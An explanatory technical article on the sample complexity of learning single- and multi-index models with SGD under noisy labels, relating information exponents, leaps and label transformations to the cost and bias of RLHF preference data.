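# How many noisy supervisory examples gradient descent needs to find a hidden target direction

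## The problem: one hidden direction, many dimensions, imperfect labels

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen to bring out the behaviour they want. Many of those examples are judgments by people or other AI models about which of the model's answers are good, and some of those judgments are wrong. Developers therefore have to decide how many judgments they need, and whether many poor ones can replace a few good ones.

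The usual supervisory example is a preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these labels are used to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard formula for the probability that a rater picks answer i over answer j, which is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where r is the score and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

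The number of examples needed matters partly because labels cost money. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and a label from a leading AI model at under one cent, so 100,000 labels cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model. The number also matters because many labels may be wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error-detection tool over five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in the cleanest dataset, 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons, and 48% in the worst. Flagged labels are suspect but not proven wrong, so the high figures may partly reflect differences of taste.

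Nobody can yet prove how many labels a real language model needs, but theorists have proved a good deal about a much simpler learner that faces the same kind of task.

### A label that depends on one direction

Let each input be a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), where every coordinate independently follows the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Fix an arrow of length 1 in this d-dimensional space and call it v, the target direction. The label depends on the input only through its projection onto that arrow, v·x = v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d:

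y = f(v·x) + noise.

The one-variable function f is the link function, and the whole rule is a single-index model. If the label depends on a few projections instead of one, it is a multi-index model. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up, and *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) notes its long history in statistics. Linear regression is the special case f(z) = z. Setting f(z) = sign(z) gives yes-or-no labels, and f(z) = z² gives phase retrieval, the task of reconstructing a signal from measurements that have lost their sign.

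Preference labels follow a single-index model when the rater's reward is linear. In a synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026), each answer is a list of 20 numbers, and its true reward is the projection of that list onto a fixed vector. The label records whether the first answer's reward, plus a little noise, exceeds the second's. Because the difference between two projections is the projection of the difference, the label depends only on the noise and the projection of x₁ − x₂ onto the fixed vector, where x₁ and x₂ are the two answers.

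In the simplest theorems, the learner is a single artificial neuron with a unit vector w. It is given f and predicts f(w·x). The overlap m = w·v measures its progress. This is the cosine of the angle between w and v, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide.

### Training on each label once

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) improves w one example at a time. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2021) analyses a version called one-pass or online SGD. At each step, the learner takes a fresh example and computes the squared loss, (y − f(w·x))². It then moves w a short way in the direction that reduces this loss fastest, rescales w to length 1, and discards the example. The number of steps therefore equals the number of labels, so a theorem about training time is also a theorem about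 how much supervision the learner needs.

The assumption is close to one common practice. Lambert reports that developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data because further passes lead to overfitting.

Each step gives SGD very little information about v. The correction to w points along the input x, up to sign and a small adjustment that keeps w on the sphere, and x is a random vector that is usually almost perpendicular to v. In the analysis by Damian and colleagues, the squared length of the correction is about d, while its component towards v is at most a constant on average, and much smaller when the overlap is small and the link function makes v hard to detect. SGD therefore has to accumulate many small movements towards v before they stand out from the much larger random motion.

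### Why a random start knows almost nothing

Suppose the learner starts with w pointing in a random direction. If we rotate the coordinates so that v lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of w. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d. For d = 1,000 that is about 0.03, an angle of roughly 88 degrees. For d = 1,000,000 it is 0.001.

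Trying random starting directions until one lands near the target is hopeless. At d = 1,000, the chance that a random direction has an overlap above 0.5 is below one in 10⁶⁰. A theorem in the University of Washington's *521 lecture 7* shows that the number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with d, so the learner has exponentially many quite different candidates to tell apart.

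Half of all random starts also have a negative overlap. This is harmless for a symmetric link function such as z², since v and −v produce identical labels. For other link functions, Ben Arous and colleagues assume that the start has a positive overlap.

Success can mean weak recovery, where the overlap reaches a fixed positive value (such as 0.1 or 0.3) that does not shrink as d grows, or strong recovery, where the overlap approaches 1. Ben Arous and colleagues use weak recovery to divide training into two phases. The overlap stays near zero and the loss barely falls during the search phase, which ends at weak recovery. In the descent phase that follows, w quickly aligns with v. A developer watching the loss curve during the search phase would see a plateau and could easily conclude that the labels were useless.

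### Hermite polynomials

How much a learner can detect at an overlap of 0.03 depends on the shape of the link function. Hermite polynomials are the tool for measuring this. After the constant He₀(z) = 1, the first four are

- He₁(z) = z
- He₂(z) = z² − 1
- He₃(z) = z³ − 3z
- He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

Hermite polynomials are useful here because they behave like perpendicular axes for functions. If z is a standard normal variable, the average of He_j(z)·He_k(z) is zero when j and k differ, and k! when they are equal. Any reasonable link function f can therefore be written as a sum of them, f = Σ (c_k/k!) He_k, where c_k is the average of f(z)·He_k(z).

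Take f(z) = z³. The averages of z², z⁴ and z⁶ for a standard normal variable are 1, 3 and 15, and odd powers average zero. So c₁ is the average of z³·z = z⁴, which is 3. The coefficient c₂ is zero because it involves only odd powers. The coefficient c₃ is the average of z³(z³ − 3z) = z⁶ − 3z⁴, which is 15 − 9 = 6. Dividing by the factorials gives z³ = 3·He₁(z) + He₃(z), which is correct because 3z + (z³ − 3z) = z³. The similar function z³ − 3z is He₃ alone, with no first-order part.

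The difference matters because of how the polynomials respond to overlap. When the learner looks along w and the truth lies along v, the average of He_k(w·x)·He_k(v·x) is k!·mᵏ. Put this into the squared loss and the average loss becomes

2 Σ (c_k²/k!)(1 − mᵏ) + the variance of the noise.

For z³ this is 18(1 − m) + 12(1 − m³), plus the noise. For z³ − 3z only the 12(1 − m³) remains. At the typical starting overlap for d = 1,000, where m² = 0.001, the first loss falls at a rate of about 18 per unit of overlap and the second at 0.036, about 500 times more slowly, even though v and the inputs are the same. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the order of the first surviving term after the constant, called the information exponent, determines the number of labels that one-pass SGD needs. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) confirms this for ordinary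 SGD.

### Two kinds of wrong label

Label errors can be random or systematic. A tired rater who means to choose the left-hand answer but clicks the right-hand one makes a random error. Such slips don't depend on what the answers say, and they cancel out over many labels. A rater who tends to choose the longer answer, whether or not it is better, makes a systematic error. This error depends on the input, and a learner trained on more of this rater's labels learns the habit more exactly.

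*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI annotators. Randomness in a model's sampled output causes the first kind of error, and consistent misclassification of certain topics is an example of the second. Using many raters does not remove the second kind because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging even when the raters work independently. They have yet to test their hypothesis that stress among annotators causes such a shift, but the statistical point does not depend on it.

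The contrast is easy to compute in the single-index model. Suppose the correct label is sign(v·x), which is either +1 or −1, and two supervisors are each wrong about 15% of the time.

The first kind of noise flips labels at random with probability p = 0.15. Bruna and Hsu give the average label for an input x as (1 − 2p)·sign(v·x), which here is 0.7·sign(v·x). The signal is weaker but still points along v, so a sound method recovers v completely with enough labels.

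The second supervisor makes no random errors but judges by a tilted direction, v + 0.5u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. *ABC-Align* builds its biased teacher the same way, by adding a random vector to the true one. The angle between v and the tilted direction is about 27 degrees, so the supervisor mislabels 27/180, or 15%, of inputs. Its labels follow a noiseless single-index model with the wrong target. A learner that fits them ever more closely converges to an overlap of 0.89 with v and remains wrong on 15% of inputs, however many labels it gets. The hope that a student can still outperform such a supervisor is called weak-to-strong generalization. A developer cannot distinguish the two supervisors by accuracy alone.

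In practice, raters disagree more on ambiguous prompts, as Pan and colleagues stress, so the chance of an error depends on the input. If errors merely cluster where v·x is close to zero, and go either way, the result is a smoother link function with the same target direction. These errors do little harm compared with errors that depend on some other feature of the answer.

Length is the best-documented such feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that the rule "prefer the longer answer" reproduces about 57% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and nearly 58% in another dataset, PRISM. Chance would give 50%. Some of the excess is probably legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better. AI raters also have strong biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that language models used as judges favoured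 sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or echo the user's opinions, roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high-noise and low-bias and AI labels the reverse. The length figures suggest that human labels are somewhat more biased than this rule implies, but if it is even roughly right, the errors in the cheaper AI labels are the ones that do not average out.

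### Why theorists use this model, and what it leaves out

The single-index model keeps two features that make neural networks hard to analyse. It is high-dimensional, and its loss is generally non-convex, so the loss surface can have flat regions and local minima, and going downhill need not lead to the best solution. The model is still solvable because the average loss above depends on the d coordinates of w only through m, which reduces a search through a thousand dimensions to following one number over time. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, call multi-index models a canonical test-bed for gradient-based algorithms for similar reasons. The single-index model also loosely resembles real systems, since language models seem to store certain concepts as almost perpendicular directions, according to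 *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025). That observation is about trained models, and it does not show that fine-tuning amounts to a search for one such direction.

The model has serious omissions. It assumes Gaussian inputs, but text is not Gaussian. Bruna and Hsu call this assumption a critical drawback of the methods that rely on it, although parts of the theory still hold for other distributions that look the same from every direction. The theory also usually assumes that the link function is known in advance, which is never true for a reward model. The theorems describe how the number of labels grows with d but mostly leave the constants open, so a developer cannot use them alone to choose between buying 10,000 labels and 50,000. It is also unclear what d should be for a network with billions of parameters. Finally, the model assumes a single fixed v, but real raters'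 judgments may shift with their circumstances, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue, or differ because the raters want different things.

The random start is probably the least realistic assumption for fine-tuning. A pretrained model has already been trained on a lot of text about what people consider honest, helpful or rude. If pretraining has turned w partly towards v, or has ruled out most of the d directions, then 1/√d is the wrong value for the initial overlap.

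## What is proved for one-pass SGD from a random start

The random start is the case theorists understand best, and it gives a baseline for judging how many labels pretraining saves. Ben Arous and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the number of labels needed, and the two bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

The theorems cover the learner described above and assume three things:

- The average loss depends on w only through the overlap m, and it keeps falling as m rises from 0 to 1. No false minimum lies between a positive overlap and the target.
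- The noise in a single example's gradient has a squared length of order d at most, and the variance of its component along v does not grow with d.
- The starting point is uniformly random over the half of the sphere where m is positive.

In a single-index model with Gaussian inputs, the first two hold if the slope of f grows no faster than a polynomial. The labels can be noisy, provided the noise is independent of the input, has mean zero and is not too heavy-tailed.

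The number of labels then depends on d and on the information exponent k:

| k | Enough for the overlap to approach 1 | Too few for the overlap to leave zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | much more than d | much less than d |
| 2 | much more than d(log d)² | much less than d log d |
| 3 or more | much more than d^(k−1)·(log d)² | much less than d^(k−1) |

Ben Arous and colleagues expect that a sharper proof would remove the extra logarithms from the middle column. For k = 2, that would leave d log d, which *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) also gives for one-pass SGD.

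The lower bound for k of 3 or more is proved only for step sizes that shrink as the number of labels grows. For larger steps, up to order 1/d, Ben Arous and colleagues proved only that d^(k/2) labels are too few. The bound is also specific to one-pass SGD. Damian and colleagues reached the target with about d^(k/2) labels by smoothing the loss, and methods that transform or reuse the labels can need even fewer, as *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes.

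### Where the exponent comes from

A short calculation that ignores unimportant constants gives the exponent k − 1 by comparing what one step gains with what it loses.

The gain comes from the slope of the average loss. Near m = 0 the first surviving Hermite term outweighs the others, so the loss falls at a rate of C·m^(k−1) per unit of overlap, where C = 2k·c_k²/k!. With step size η, one step therefore raises the overlap on average by about

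η·C·m^(k−1).

For z³ − 3z the constant C is 36.

The cost comes from noise. Each gradient carries noise of squared length about d, nearly all of it perpendicular to both w and v. A step stretches w to a squared length of about 1 + η²d. Rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks all of its components, including the one along v, and this takes away about η²·d·m/2 of overlap. The step makes progress only if the gain is larger than the cost, which requires

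η < 2C·m^(k−2)/d.

For k ≥ 3, this condition is strictest at the start, where m is about 1/√d and the largest useful step is of order d^(−k/2). For k = 2, the condition does not depend on the overlap, so the largest useful step is of order 1/d throughout. For k = 1, the condition is strictest near the end, when m is close to 1, and the largest useful step there is also of order 1/d.

It remains to count the steps from 1/√d up to a fixed overlap such as 0.5.

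- For k = 1 the gain per step is constant, so the climb takes about 1/(ηC) steps, which is of order d.
- For k = 2 the gain is proportional to m, so m grows exponentially. The climb takes about (log d)/(2ηC) steps, which is of order d log d.
- For k of 3 or more, solving dm/dt = ηC·m^(k−1) gives about m0^(−(k−2))/((k−2)ηC) steps, where m0 is the starting overlap. Putting in m0 = 1/√d contributes a factor d^((k−2)/2), and the step size contributes d^(k/2). Their product is d^(k−1).

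A smaller starting overlap m0 increases the number of labels needed, both because the pull on w is weaker and because a weaker pull requires smaller steps. For k ≥ 3, SGD needs about d·m0^(−2(k−2)) labels, so even a modestly better start would greatly reduce the number.

The calculation so far leaves out the random changes that noise makes to m directly. Each one is about as large as η, and after T steps they add up to about η√T. With η = d^(−k/2) and T = d^(k−1), the total is 1/√d, as large as the starting overlap. The step size therefore has to be a small fraction ε of d^(−k/2), or the noise can cancel the starting overlap. For k of 3 or more, *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) proves a bound on the number of steps proportional to d^(k−1)/ε and a bound on the chance of failure proportional to ε, so halving the guaranteed risk of failure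 doubles the number of labels.

### What this means at a thousand dimensions

With d = 1,000, and with constants and the extra logarithms dropped, the theory gives these figures:

| k | Link functions | Initial pull, m0^(k−1) | Step size | Labels for the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | z; z³; max(z, 0) | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10³ |
| 2 | z²; the absolute value of z | 0.03 | 10⁻³ | 7 × 10³ |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁶ |
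| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3; z²·e^(−z²) | 0.00003 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁹ |

Doubling the dimension roughly doubles the first two figures, multiplies the third by four and the fourth by eight.

Even a simple-looking function can be hard to learn. The last entry, z²·e^(−z²), an example from *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026), is a smooth curve with two humps. Its first and third Hermite coefficients vanish because it is symmetric, and its second happens to be exactly zero.

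Exact cancellation of this kind is rare, and for most functions k is at most 2. But a small k does not guarantee fast learning, because k depends only on whether a coefficient is zero, not on how small it is. Adding 0.01z to z³ − 3z lowers k from 3 to 1, yet at d = 1,000 the new term's initial pull is only 0.0002, against 0.036 from the cubic part. The cubic part has the stronger initial pull until d reaches about 180,000, so in practice such a learner still faces the k = 3 plateau. Barzilai and Shamir's *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* analyses an extreme case, a sine wave that oscillates faster as d grows. It has k = 1, but its first coefficient is exponentially small, and the paper proves that SGD on a two-layer network of polynomial width cannot learn it in a polynomial number of steps.

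Preference labels are an easy case if the reward is linear. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that k = 1 for a family of models that includes logistic regression, as long as the link function is strictly increasing and training maximises the likelihood of the labels. With a linear reward, the standard reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers, so it belongs to this family. A higher k requires a label that both rises and falls along the target direction. If raters thought the average amount of some quality was ideal, and disliked both more and less of it, k would be 2.

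All of these figures assume that the learner knows f. If it fits some other function g, only the Hermite orders that f and g share contribute to the average gradient, and Ben Arous and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. If the learner fits a straight line to labels generated by z² − 1, the average loss is completely flat and its estimate drifts around the sphere indefinitely. If f and g agree in their second-order part but have opposite signs in their fourth, the loss can take the form m⁴ − m². The learner then leaves the plateau as fast as in the k = 2 case but gets stuck at an overlap of 1/√2, or 45 degrees from the target.

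### Almost all the labels go into the search

Ben Arous and colleagues also proved that once the overlap reaches any fixed positive value, SGD needs only about d more labels to bring w close to v, whatever the value of k. This is because when m is constant, the factor m^(k−1) in the calculation above is constant too, so the pull no longer fades as d grows and steps of order 1/d are safe.

At d = 1,000 and k = 3, the search takes about a million labels and the descent about a thousand. At the same d with k = 4, the descent accounts for one label in a million. The imbalance is much milder for k = 2, where the ratio of descent to search is about 1/log d, which is roughly 1/7 at d = 1,000 and 1/14 at d = 1,000,000. The search therefore takes almost all the labels for k = 2 only in the limit of large d, and at realistic sizes the neglected constants could easily matter more than the logarithm.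 For k = 1, the two phases take comparable numbers of labels and there is no real plateau.

Progress within the search is also uneven. In the noise-free equation, the first doubling of the overlap, from 0.03 to 0.06, uses half of all the labels for k = 3 and three quarters for k = 4. Halfway through a k = 3 run on z³ − 3z, the reducible part of the loss has fallen by only about 0.025%. Stopping the run there would seem reasonable, but it would discard half a million useful labels.

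Simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues at d = 3,000 show the same contrast. The learner received 300,000 labels for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and used most of them in the search in both cases. Runs took different paths during the search because noise outweighs signal in that phase. When the learner started from an overlap of 0.5, every run followed the predicted curve closely, and 1.5 million labels were more than enough for either function.

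Physicists had already studied such plateaus in the 1990s. In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla found an analytic solution for one-pass gradient descent in two-layer networks that becomes exact as the number of input coordinates grows. Learning in these networks can stall in a "symmetric phase", before the hidden units take on different roles. In *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, Vicente and Caticha (1997) derived an update rule that learns as much as possible from each example, which greatly shortened these plateaus in their simulations. Part of the wait therefore comes from the update rule rather than a lack of information in the labels.

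### Several hidden directions

A judgment of quality may well depend on more than one direction. The number of examples needed then depends on whether the learner can find the directions one at a time or has to find several at once.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, capture this with a number they call the leap. They write the target as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials in z₁, z₂ and so on, the projections of the input onto the hidden directions. When the products are put in order, each one may bring in projections that the earlier ones lacked, and a new projection that enters through He_j counts j times. The leap is the largest count for any one product, in the order that makes this maximum smallest. For the single polynomial He_k(z₁), the leap is k, the same as the information exponent.

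Their central conjecture is that one-pass SGD on an ordinary neural network needs about d^(L−1) labels for a leap L of 2 or more, and about d labels for L = 1. The consequences are easiest to see when every input coordinate is +1 or −1, so that the terms are plain products. At d = 1,000:

- The six-way product z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ has leap 6 and needs about 10¹⁵ labels.
- If the target also contains the term z₁z₂z₃, the leap falls to 3 and the number to about 10⁶.
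- The full staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ has leap 1 and needs about 10³.

The staircase takes fewer examples to learn than the six-way product alone because learning each term helps the network find the next coordinate. The gradient points clearly towards z₁ from the beginning. Once the network has picked up z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes the gradient point clearly towards z₂, and so on for the remaining coordinates. With the six-way product alone, the network has to align with all six coordinates before any of them lowers the loss noticeably. The leap measures how a judgment is built, so it can be small even when the judgment involves many conditions. If a rater approves an answer only when six separate conditions all hold, the labels have leap 1, because each condition on its own is correlated with approval.

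The loss for such targets alternates between plateaus and drops. Abbe and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, where a saddle is a flat spot on the loss surface that still has a way down. They trained a network of 300 neurons at d = 100 on a target whose successive terms involve 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in that order, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. The longest plateau came last, after three drops, so when the loss levels off after good progress, the network may still be partway to learning another term.

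The proofs cover much less than the conjecture. In 2022, the same three researchers showed that a two-layer network can learn the four-term staircase in a number of steps proportional to d, and that the four-way product alone takes longer. The 2023 proofs cover larger leaps, but only for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, hidden directions along the coordinate axes, and nested terms. The proofs also assume that the layers are trained one at a time, with an added projection step that practitioners do not use. One result is that, for a single product, if first-layer training ends a logarithmic factor too soon, no choice of second-layer weights can fit the target, even with unlimited data.

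The lowest-order term does not always determine how many labels SGD needs. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2025) studies a target that applies one link function to each of P perpendicular directions and adds up the results. Suppose that the link function has a second-order term and that its next nonzero term is of order L. The second-order term reveals the subspace that the directions span, but not the individual directions, because a sum of squares stays the same when the axes are rotated within that subspace. SGD can then use the higher-order term to find the directions by searching only P dimensions, and it needs about d·P^(L−1) labels in total. Without the second-order term, one-pass SGD would need about P·d^(L−1). For d = 1,000, P = 10 and L = 4, that is a million labels with the second-order term and ten billion without it (the theorem requires P to be larger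 than some power of log d, so these figures only illustrate the scaling).

The factor d remains in Ren and Lee's result even after the search has narrowed to P dimensions, because the learner still updates all d coordinates and the noise in all of them limits the step size. Narrowing the search strengthens the signal but does not by itself reduce the noise in the updates.

### Ordinary SGD

The theorem of Ben Arous and colleagues describes an idealized algorithm that rescales w after every step and, for large k, takes extremely small steps. Practitioners do neither, but Barzilai and Shamir proved in 2026 that ordinary SGD does not escape the plateau sooner. Without rescaling, and with steps as large as about 1/√d, it still needs at least d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For k = 3 at d = 1,000, this result allows steps about a thousand times larger than those in the table above.

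Their argument starts from the fact that every update to a neuron's weights is a multiple of the input x, so after many steps the weights are a weighted sum of random inputs. If the multipliers were fixed in advance, this sum would point in a random direction, and its overlap with v would stay near 1/√d. The multipliers actually depend on the inputs and on earlier updates, but Barzilai and Shamir showed that the overlap still stays near 1/√d, provided that rare, enormous gradients do not dominate the sum.

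They proved that this condition holds for two-layer networks with common activation functions, but for deeper networks they had to assume it, along with a width well below √d. Their proofs also replace squared error with the correlation loss, which decreases as the product of prediction and label increases. They analyze only updates from one example at a time, but expect that averaging over batches would reduce the number of steps without changing the number of labels.

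### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The results extend furthest for rotationally symmetric distributions, where Bruna and colleagues recovered the Gaussian rates with a suitably adapted exponent. The loss can now have false minima close to m = 0, so the starting overlap has to exceed 1/√d by some constant factor. The probability that a random start meets this condition does not shrink as d grows, so a few restarts are enough.

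The guarantees weaken quickly without that symmetry. For inputs whose two-dimensional projections are all within about 1/√d of Gaussian, Bruna and colleagues proved a guarantee for link functions with k up to 2, but their proof needs a better random start than usual, which might take polynomially many attempts to find. They could not tell whether this requirement is necessary or a weakness of the proof. For inputs with independent, non-Gaussian coordinates, they offered a conjecture.

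Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, have since proved that for inputs with independent coordinates, the overlap follows the same curve as with Gaussian inputs over a number of steps proportional to d. This holds as long as the coordinates have the same mean and variance as the Gaussian ones and both the start and the target are spread across many coordinates. A start concentrated on a few coordinates can break the agreement, even in phase retrieval.

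Their positive result is of little help with the search phase. For k of 2 or more, the limiting curve that starts at zero overlap stays there. Escape depends on the behaviour at the scale of 1/√d, where Gheissari and Jagannath found that the input distribution matters. They took a link function with k = 2 and inputs with a non-zero third moment, meaning that each coordinate is skewed to one side. The skew adds a push of order 1/√d to the overlap, as large as the pull that the labels exert at a random start. Real inputs could therefore make the plateau shorter or longer than the Gaussian theory predicts. The theory is most robust for the descent, which uses few of the labels.

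## What is proved for other ways of using the same labels

With the link function z³ − 3z and d = 1,000, one-pass SGD needs about a million labels to find the target direction, although far fewer contain enough information to locate it. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves that, given the link function, a brute-force search over all directions recovers v to within an error ε from about d/ε² labels. For a fixed ε, that is a fixed multiple of 1,000. No computer could run such a search, but the result means that the long plateau comes mostly from the algorithm. Theorists have since found fast algorithms that close much of the gap.

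### Statistical queries

Lower bounds for whole classes of algorithms come from the statistical query model, a simplified picture of learning. The learner submits a function q(x, y) and receives the average of q over the data distribution, with an error of up to τ. It never handles individual examples. An average over n real examples has an error of about 1/√n, so theorists translate a required τ into n ≈ 1/τ² labels.

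A correlational query is the special case in which q is the label times a function of the input, y·h(x). Training on squared error uses labels only in this way, because the gradient for one neuron is proportional to (f(w·x) − y)·f′(w·x)·x, where y is only multiplied by a function of x. The other term doesn't contain the label, so it holds no information about v.

In their work on smoothing, Damian and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to correlational queries needs a tolerance of about d^(−k/4), up to logarithms, unless it makes exponentially many queries. This corresponds to d^(k/2) labels. At d = 1,000, that is about 32,000 labels for k = 3 and a million for k = 4, while one-pass SGD needs a million and a billion, respectively.

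The translation from τ to n is a heuristic. The model allows worst-case errors, while sampling errors are random, so a correlational lower bound does not strictly apply to SGD. Some versions of SGD need fewer samples than the translated bound.

### Smoothing the loss

Damian and colleagues matched the correlational bound by changing the loss. Their learner still uses each example once, but it replaces the loss at w with the average loss over points reached by moving a distance λ from w in a random perpendicular direction and rescaling to length 1. The best λ is d^(1/4), or about 5.6 at d = 1,000, so these points are far from w.

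Averaging over such distant points weakens the pull towards v but reduces the noise much more. Near a random start with odd k, it divides the pull by λ and the length of the noise by λᵏ. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the pull becomes about 6 times weaker and the noise 178 times shorter. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared pull divided by the squared length of the noise, rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶.

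Smoothing stops helping once the overlap reaches d^(−1/4), about 0.18 here, because from that point plain SGD also needs only d^(k/2) labels. In general, the search needs about d^(k−1)/λ^(2k−4) labels, so it needs more labels when λ is smaller.

Damian and colleagues ran simulations with the third, fourth and fifth Hermite polynomials and d from 256 to 8,192, using a learner that knew the link function. In all three cases, the number of labels needed to reach a squared overlap of 0.5 grew as a power of d, with a fitted exponent close to k/2. They conjecture that ordinary minibatch SGD can achieve the same rate without explicit smoothing, because its noise moves the weights around a point and so averages the loss over nearby weights. Nobody has proved this, and SGD would need a well-tuned learning rate and batch size.

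### Transforming the label

The correlational bound holds only while the learner works with y itself. Take noiseless labels y = z³ − 3z, where z = v·x, and square them:

y² = z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 9z².

The first Hermite coefficient of y² is zero because it is an even function of z. The second is the average of y²(z² − 1) = z⁸ − 7z⁶ + 15z⁴ − 9z². For a standard normal variable, z⁸, z⁶, z⁴ and z² average 105, 15, 3 and 1, so the coefficient is 105 − 105 + 45 − 9 = 36. Squaring the labels therefore lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, so SGD on the squared labels needs about 7,000 labels instead of a million.

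Cubing the label works even better. The average of y³·z is the average of z¹⁰ − 9z⁸ + 27z⁶ − 27z⁴, which is 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324. The cubed label therefore has an information exponent of 1, and the plateau disappears.

The generative exponent, k*, is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Equivalently, it is the smallest order k at which the average of He_k(z) over examples that share a label is non-zero for some labels. For z³ − 3z, k* is 1.

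Transforming the labels can help even when correlational queries on the original labels give no information about the direction. In an example from the 2024 paper by Damian and colleagues, y = z·ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero. The average label is zero for every input, so the information exponent is infinite. But the average of y² for a given input is proportional to z², so k* is 2.

Every polynomial link function has a generative exponent of 1 or 2. A polynomial grows without limit in size as z moves away from zero, so only an extreme z can produce a very large positive or negative label. Among examples whose labels exceed a high enough threshold in size, z² − 1 is positive on average. Replacing each label with 1 if it passes the threshold and 0 otherwise therefore gives a non-zero second-order coefficient, so the generative exponent is at most 2. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024),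 in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, trace this construction to earlier work by Chen and Meka.

Whether k* is 1 or 2 depends on whether f is even. If f is even, z and −z produce the same label, so no function of the label can correlate with z, and k* is 2. Lee and colleagues proved that if f is not even, some power of the label has a non-zero first-order coefficient, so k* is 1. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses the same rule as background for its analysis of students trained by weak supervisors.

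The argument fails for bounded link functions. The link function z²·e^(−z²) has k = 4, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) give its generative exponent k* as 4 too in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, so no transformation of the labels lowers the exponent. Damian and colleagues (2024) construct smooth link functions with every possible k*.

That paper also proves that an efficient learner using ordinary statistical queries, where q can be any function of x and y, needs about d^(k*/2) labels. A second lower bound, for methods based on low-degree polynomials, gives the same rate but depends on an unproved conjecture. The paper's algorithm achieves this rate, or d if that is larger. Chen and colleagues later matched the rate, up to logarithmic factors, by training a two-layer network with gradients. Their method combines a label transformation with random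 perturbations of the weights, and requires knowing k* but not the full link function. They tested it on z²·e^(−z²) with d from 37 to 122. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grew roughly as d², which matches the predicted rate for k* = 4.

Transforming the labels does not lower the information exponent when they are binary, which matters for preference data. If y can only be +1 or −1, every transformation of it has the form a + b·y, so k* = k. This makes no difference with a linear reward, where k is already 1, but when raters prefer a moderate amount of some quality, k stays at 2.

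Heavy noise is another limit, since Defilippis and colleagues found that it can reopen a large gap between the information in the labels and what efficient algorithms can extract, including for even link functions with k* = 2.

### Using each example twice

SGD can transform labels without anyone designing the transformation. Suppose it takes two steps in a row on the same example, and the neuron has activation function σ. Ignoring the part of the gradient that contains no label, the first step adds η·y·σ′(w·x)·x to w. The squared length of x is about d, so this changes the projection w·x by about ηd·y·σ′(w·x). The second step then multiplies x by

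y·σ′(w·x + ηd·y·σ′(w·x)).

This is a non-linear function of y. Its power series has terms in y², y³ and so on, each of which acts as a transformed label.

Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained this way can learn any polynomial link function from about d labels, up to powers of log d. For k* of 3 or more, the number of labels is d^(k*−1), which is the one-pass rate with k* in place of k. The result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that SGD on squared error needs at least d^(k/2) labels, even with repeated data. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) independently proved in *Repetita Iuvant* that about d(log d)² labels are enough for weak recovery with any polynomial link function.

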